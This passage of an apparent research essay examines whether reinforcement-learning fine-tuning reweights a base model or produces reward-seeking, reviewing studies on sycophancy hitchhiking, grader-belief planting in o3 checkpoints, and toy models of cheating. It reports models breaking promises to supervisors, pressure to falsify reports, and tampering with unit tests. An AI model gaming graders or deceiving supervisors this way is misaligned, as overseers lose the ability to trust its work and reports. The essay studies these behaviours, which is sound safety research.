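where π* is the optimum for β. A developer who has the reference model and one tuned model can therefore imitate a weaker or stronger penalty without further training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) do this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* by mixing the two models' next-token scores during generation. In their experiments, the mixtures performed much like models retrained at the corresponding strength.

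The formula is exact for whole responses but only approximate for tokens. In the earlier A/B example, where the model writes both tokens, tuning with β = 0.5 makes A the first token 70% of the time. At β = 1, the true optimum puts A first 50% of the time, while mixing next-token probabilities puts it first 60% of the time. At β = 0.25, the two figures are 98% and 85%, respectively.

The match is weak evidence for reweighting. A mixture of two closely related networks will often behave like something in between, whether or not either is near π*. An agent trained to the optimum of the same objective would also pass the test, because the test measures only output probabilities.

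In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) checked how the Llama-2-7B base model ranked each token that the chat version wrote, given the same preceding text. The token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that had shifted most were mostly stylistic, such as transitions and safety warnings.

This is what one would expect if tuning adjusts a predictor lightly. But about 16 tokens in a 200-token response still fall outside the top three, and one of them can change a yes to a no. A model choosing its words to win approval would also need ordinary grammar between the words that matter. And because the base model continues the chat model's text, the comparison understates how differently the two would write on their own. (Mixtral likewise came to predict empty replies once a few had appeared.)

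Calibration gives a different kind of evidence. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that a model tuned with RLHF looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that setting the temperature to T = 2.5 throughout largely fixed this. Setting the temperature to T means raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling.

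If a single temperature undoes the damage, tuning must have reweighted the base model's answers roughly by raising their probabilities to a power. A reward unrelated to the base model's confidence would have moved some answers up and others down, which no temperature could reverse. The finding suggests that tuning preserved the base model's uncertainty, though an agent trying to answer correctly would also have good reason to keep that information.

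### Why would tuning sharpen the base model?

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) offers an explanation based on the raters. It proposes that people prefer familiar, fluent text even when it is no better, a tendency it calls typicality bias. The reward that fits their choices is then

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π0(y)

where r_true is the quality developers want to measure and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

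π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good responses, tuning therefore sharpens the reference model by raising its probabilities to the power γ, and sampling at temperature γ would restore the original proportions. Suppose π0 produces two equally good jokes in a 60/40 split and α is 0.1. The more typical joke then appears 69% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99% of the time with β = 0.01. Without the bias, it would stay at 60% for either β. This is the purest case of the double counting described earlier, because the raters' evidence already includes the prior.

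To check for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. A base model's log probability predicted which response people had rated as more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. These estimates depend on how one scales the log probabilities of long texts, so they are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large γ is in any particular chat model. Responses matched on correctness can also still differ in other qualities, such as clarity, that may go along with typical wording.

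As a remedy, the paper prompts the model for several responses along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. The tuned model had evidently kept more of the base model's range than its ordinary answers showed. A predictor would behave this way because the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a spread of answers, but so would an assistant trying to do what the user asked.

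All of these results concern chat models, mostly tuned on single responses. They fit the reweighting account well, but none was designed to detect reward seeking.

### Which traits does task training amplify?

For reinforcement learning on tasks, the most direct attempt to treat training as reweighting borrows from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each pair of prompt and response a trait score s, such as 1 if the response is sycophantic and 0 if not. Let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that pair. The average trait level then changes by

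ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

with the covariance taken over the model's outputs before the step. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. (It has a second term for traits whose score itself changes during training, such as a pattern in the network's internal activity.)

A trait can therefore spread even though the reward ignores it, if it tends to occur in responses that training makes more probable. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. Such a trait can also spread early in training and decline later. In the three-reply example, suppose that only the second reply contains a joke and that the reward ignores jokes. The share of replies with a joke rises from 25% under π0 to 39% at β = 1, but falls almost to zero at β = 0.1 because the third reply has displaced the second.

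Soubki and colleagues tested their estimates on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt contained a hint from "another person", which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They measured sycophancy by giving the model 512 held-out questions with two different wrong hints and counting how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it. Over 100 updates, the sum of the estimated covariances closely followed the measured change in sycophancy.

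The close match gives little support to the reweighting view, because the Price equation follows from the definition of an average. It holds for any update to any model that already gave each response some probability, whether the network is a predictor, an agent or a lookup table. The experiment does show that about 2,000 sampled responses per update are enough to estimate the covariance in a small model, which is useful for monitoring. It doesn't show whether ω has the form exp(r/β)/Z, as the Bayesian reading requires.

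*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a stricter test because it compares models with an ideal belief. Its models choose between using a key, which usually works, and switching to a hammer. Before reinforcement learning, they hedged between the options much as their training text did. Afterwards, they switched less where switching didn't increase reward and more where it did. This moved them away from the ideal belief and, on held-out problems, closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best policy.

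This counts against the view that tuning gives the model better-informed beliefs, but not against the formula for π*, which also moves probability toward reward. The results are harder to reconcile with π* when the hammer is very rare. When the training text switched in 1 of 23 decisions, nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to use the hammer. When switching was rarer still, training removed between a quarter and a half of the little probability that the base model had given it. If the hammer is the best choice at some decision, π* makes it more probable there at every β, because exp(r/β) for the highest reward can't be less than the average Z. Training that makes it less probable there is reinforcing whatever it happened to sample rather than approximating the posterior.

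### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by making the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. The paper defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior causally depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is close to the test for agents that Kenton and colleagues proposed, with the grader's verdict as the consequence that changes.

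Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI used synthetic document fine-tuning to give models beliefs about what graders prefer. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but the beliefs were false and often odd, and capable models recognize when something looks like a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users, reasoning that graders would reward this. The researchers wrote a description of a world in which the belief is true, had a language model turn it into about 4,600 documents such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, and trained the model under study to predict those documents as it would any other text. The documents describe what someone prefers or rewards but never show an AI acting on it, since the model could then simply imitate the behavior.

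Planting a single belief was not enough to show what a model was pursuing. If a model reads that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python code, and starts writing them, it may be seeking a high score, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in models they had deliberately trained to please one party. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions and inferred that the leadership must want them.

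They therefore planted two opposing beliefs at once. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, and another copy learned the reverse. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

rate(comprehensions | grader wants them, users don't) − rate(comprehensions | users want them, grader doesn't)

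A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The full paper mostly uses the difference in log-odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

The researchers repeated this for two other coding style choices (single or double quotation marks, and whether code catches errors or stops at them) and for every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The EU law served as a control, since a model has little reason to favor it. To validate the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, though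 less than the original gpt-oss-120b did.

### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of style, pair of parties and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

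Averaged over the tasks, the gap in favor of the grader over each of the other three parties (users, leadership and EU law) grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. Better absorption of the documents should have widened those gaps too, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The growth was clear on short programming problems and one agentic task, and mixed on two other sets.

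The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete the job without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

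| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Telling it that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, but telling it that the grader rewards honesty almost ended the behavior, even though those documents also said that the leadership wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

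In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasons that the grader will run unit tests, and decides to make the promise and then break it. In another, a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. The researchers picked these examples for their clarity. On tests designed to bring out such behavior, the early and late checkpoints each reasoned openly about graders in roughly 30% of transcripts, although their behavior depended on the grader to very different degrees.

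Models that had learned to cheat also responded more to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks with reinforcement learning until they tampered with the unit tests. This training raised the average gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b. In Kimi K2.5, which seemed to Redwood less deeply affected by the training, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention unit tests, and a habit of editing test files wouldn't by itself make a model respond to a grader's preference about comprehensions. The training therefore seems to have taught something more general.

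### How far does the result extend?

The rising trend comes from a single training run of one model. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, unlike the long projects where reward-seeking would matter most. Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly check whether the fine-tuning altered anything besides the planted beliefs. Differences between the sets of documents could also favor one party, but they were the same at every checkpoint, so they can't explain a change between checkpoints.

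vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had needed many revisions of their documents and training recipe to get reliable results. They had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward seeker or that it hadn't adopted the planted beliefs. Olmo 3 also differs from o3 in its developer, training tasks and amount of reinforcement learning. For now, the safest conclusion is that long reinforcement learning on tasks can produce reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

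### Could a predictor do the same?

Højmark and colleagues found that the late checkpoint lost its preference for finishing tasks when it read about a different grader, so the preference wasn't attached to the text of its answers. This is hard to explain if tuning reweights texts according to their content, permanently favoring certain styles and answers, as one version of the Bayesian reading holds.

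Tuning might instead have taught a predictor to condition on the grader's approval. Such a model multiplies the probability of each response by its estimate of how likely the grader is to accept it. New documents about the grader change that estimate and therefore the outputs, while documents about the leadership have no effect. The grader gap would be large and would grow as the condition became stronger. Hubinger and colleagues' worry about which conditional a reward selects applies here, because "this text is helpful" and "the grader accepts this text" fit the same training data.

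The persona account explains the result too. A model that has completed millions of graded exercises could reasonably infer that the Assistant is a character who works for the grade. Cheating students and scheming employees are common in ordinary writing, so a broken promise need not come from a non-human goal. The late checkpoint clearly shows one of the signs suggested earlier of a goal in the network itself, since it gives up a behavior when it learns that the scoring has changed.

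The experiment is much better at showing what the model's behavior is aimed at than at showing whether a predictor or an agent produces it. For most safety purposes, the aim matters more, because a predictor that conditions on the grader's approval will break the same promises as an agent that wants that approval.

### How a rare strategy could take over

If o3 learned to seek reward during training, one would like to know why, since a model can earn a high reward without ever representing the grader. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every situation. *Physics of RL* explores this question with a toy model. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on habits specific to the task. If p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, the expected reward is

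p · (reward when seeking it) + (1 − p) · (reward from local habits)

During training, the model uses reward-seeking more often if reward-seeking currently earns more reward than the local habits do. Each approach also improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. What the model learns in one environment can carry over to others.

In a single environment, a strategy that starts out rare will often lose. Suppose reward-seeking appears in one attempt per 1,000 and earns 0.2 more than local habits. Under plain policy gradient, the log-odds of using it rise at a rate of p · (1 − p) · 0.2, where p is the fraction of attempts that use it, so they rise very slowly while p is small. The strategy would take about 5,000 units of time to reach half of all attempts. If local habits catch up after 50 units, the advantage disappears long before then.

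Now suppose the model trains on 100 environments at once, and the tendency to reason about reward carries over fully between them while local habits don't carry over at all. Each environment then strengthens the same shared tendency, so the time falls to about 50 units and reward-seeking can win. If reward-seeking had started at one attempt in 10,000, it would have needed about 1,000 environments. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar relationship, in which the number of environments needed grows as a power of the strategy's initial rarity, giving a nearly straight line on a log-log plot.

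Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalizes such arguments in a framework called trait selection decomposition. It aims to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common, and tests the framework on real reinforcement learning runs. Such measurements could test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

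The reward-seeking hypothesis depends heavily on which skills transfer. *Physics of RL* assumes that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help a model that reasons about reward, an assumption its author calls unrealistic. One commenter objected that the theoretical model attaches no penalty to either skill. If reward-seeking needs task-specific skill to get anything done, training might do better to improve that skill directly. In another exchange, someone pointed out that arithmetic also works across environments and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favor general abilities of every kind, and reward-seeking is one candidate.

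### Spreading by reweighting

In the toy model, training amplifies reward-seeking that the starting model already showed occasionally, so the rise of a reward seeker is itself a reweighting of prior strategies. Consistent with this, a trait that no response displayed at the start never appeared in Soubki and colleagues' simulations. A Bayesian could even derive the prediction that training on more varied environments favors reward-seeking. Suppose a predictor treats reward-seeking as a hidden trait of a single author, and success in each environment is 1.2 times as probable if the author has it. Each success in a new environment then multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.2, so 38 successes outweigh a prior of one in 1,000.

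The two accounts do differ in how quickly the required number of environments grows as the prior shrinks. For a prior of one in a million, Bayes' rule requires 76 environments, only twice as many as before, while the simplified policy-gradient calculation requires 1,000 times as many. Researchers could test this on small models by fine-tuning them to start with different rates of reward-seeking and then varying the number of training environments. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments much like this and says existing large runs are too complicated to analyze.

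The research group Geodesic has studied a toy model in which an aligned motive and a misaligned one lead to identical behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. The reward is therefore the same for both. Under Bayes' rule, their relative odds would never change, as with the sincere helper and the pretender. Under policy gradient, the odds shift further toward the more common motive, as they do toward the more common of two equally rewarded responses. The training curves look the same whichever motive is gaining. When updates come from small samples, chance also matters, and runs that start from an even split can end up with opposite motives.

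Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and can pass all of them by cheating. If cheating is rare at first, training teaches honest solutions, but with enough further training the model starts cheating on all the tasks. Conditioning the starting model exactly on passing each task would give a different result. Suppose that honest attempts always succeed on the solvable tasks and that the model starts out cheating 1% of the time. The conditioned model would still cheat 1% of the time on those tasks and would always cheat on the rest, for an overall rate of about 21%. So if a tuned model cheats far more often than its starting model did on problems it can solve honestly, it has learned a general strategy that reweighting its answers task by task would not have produced.
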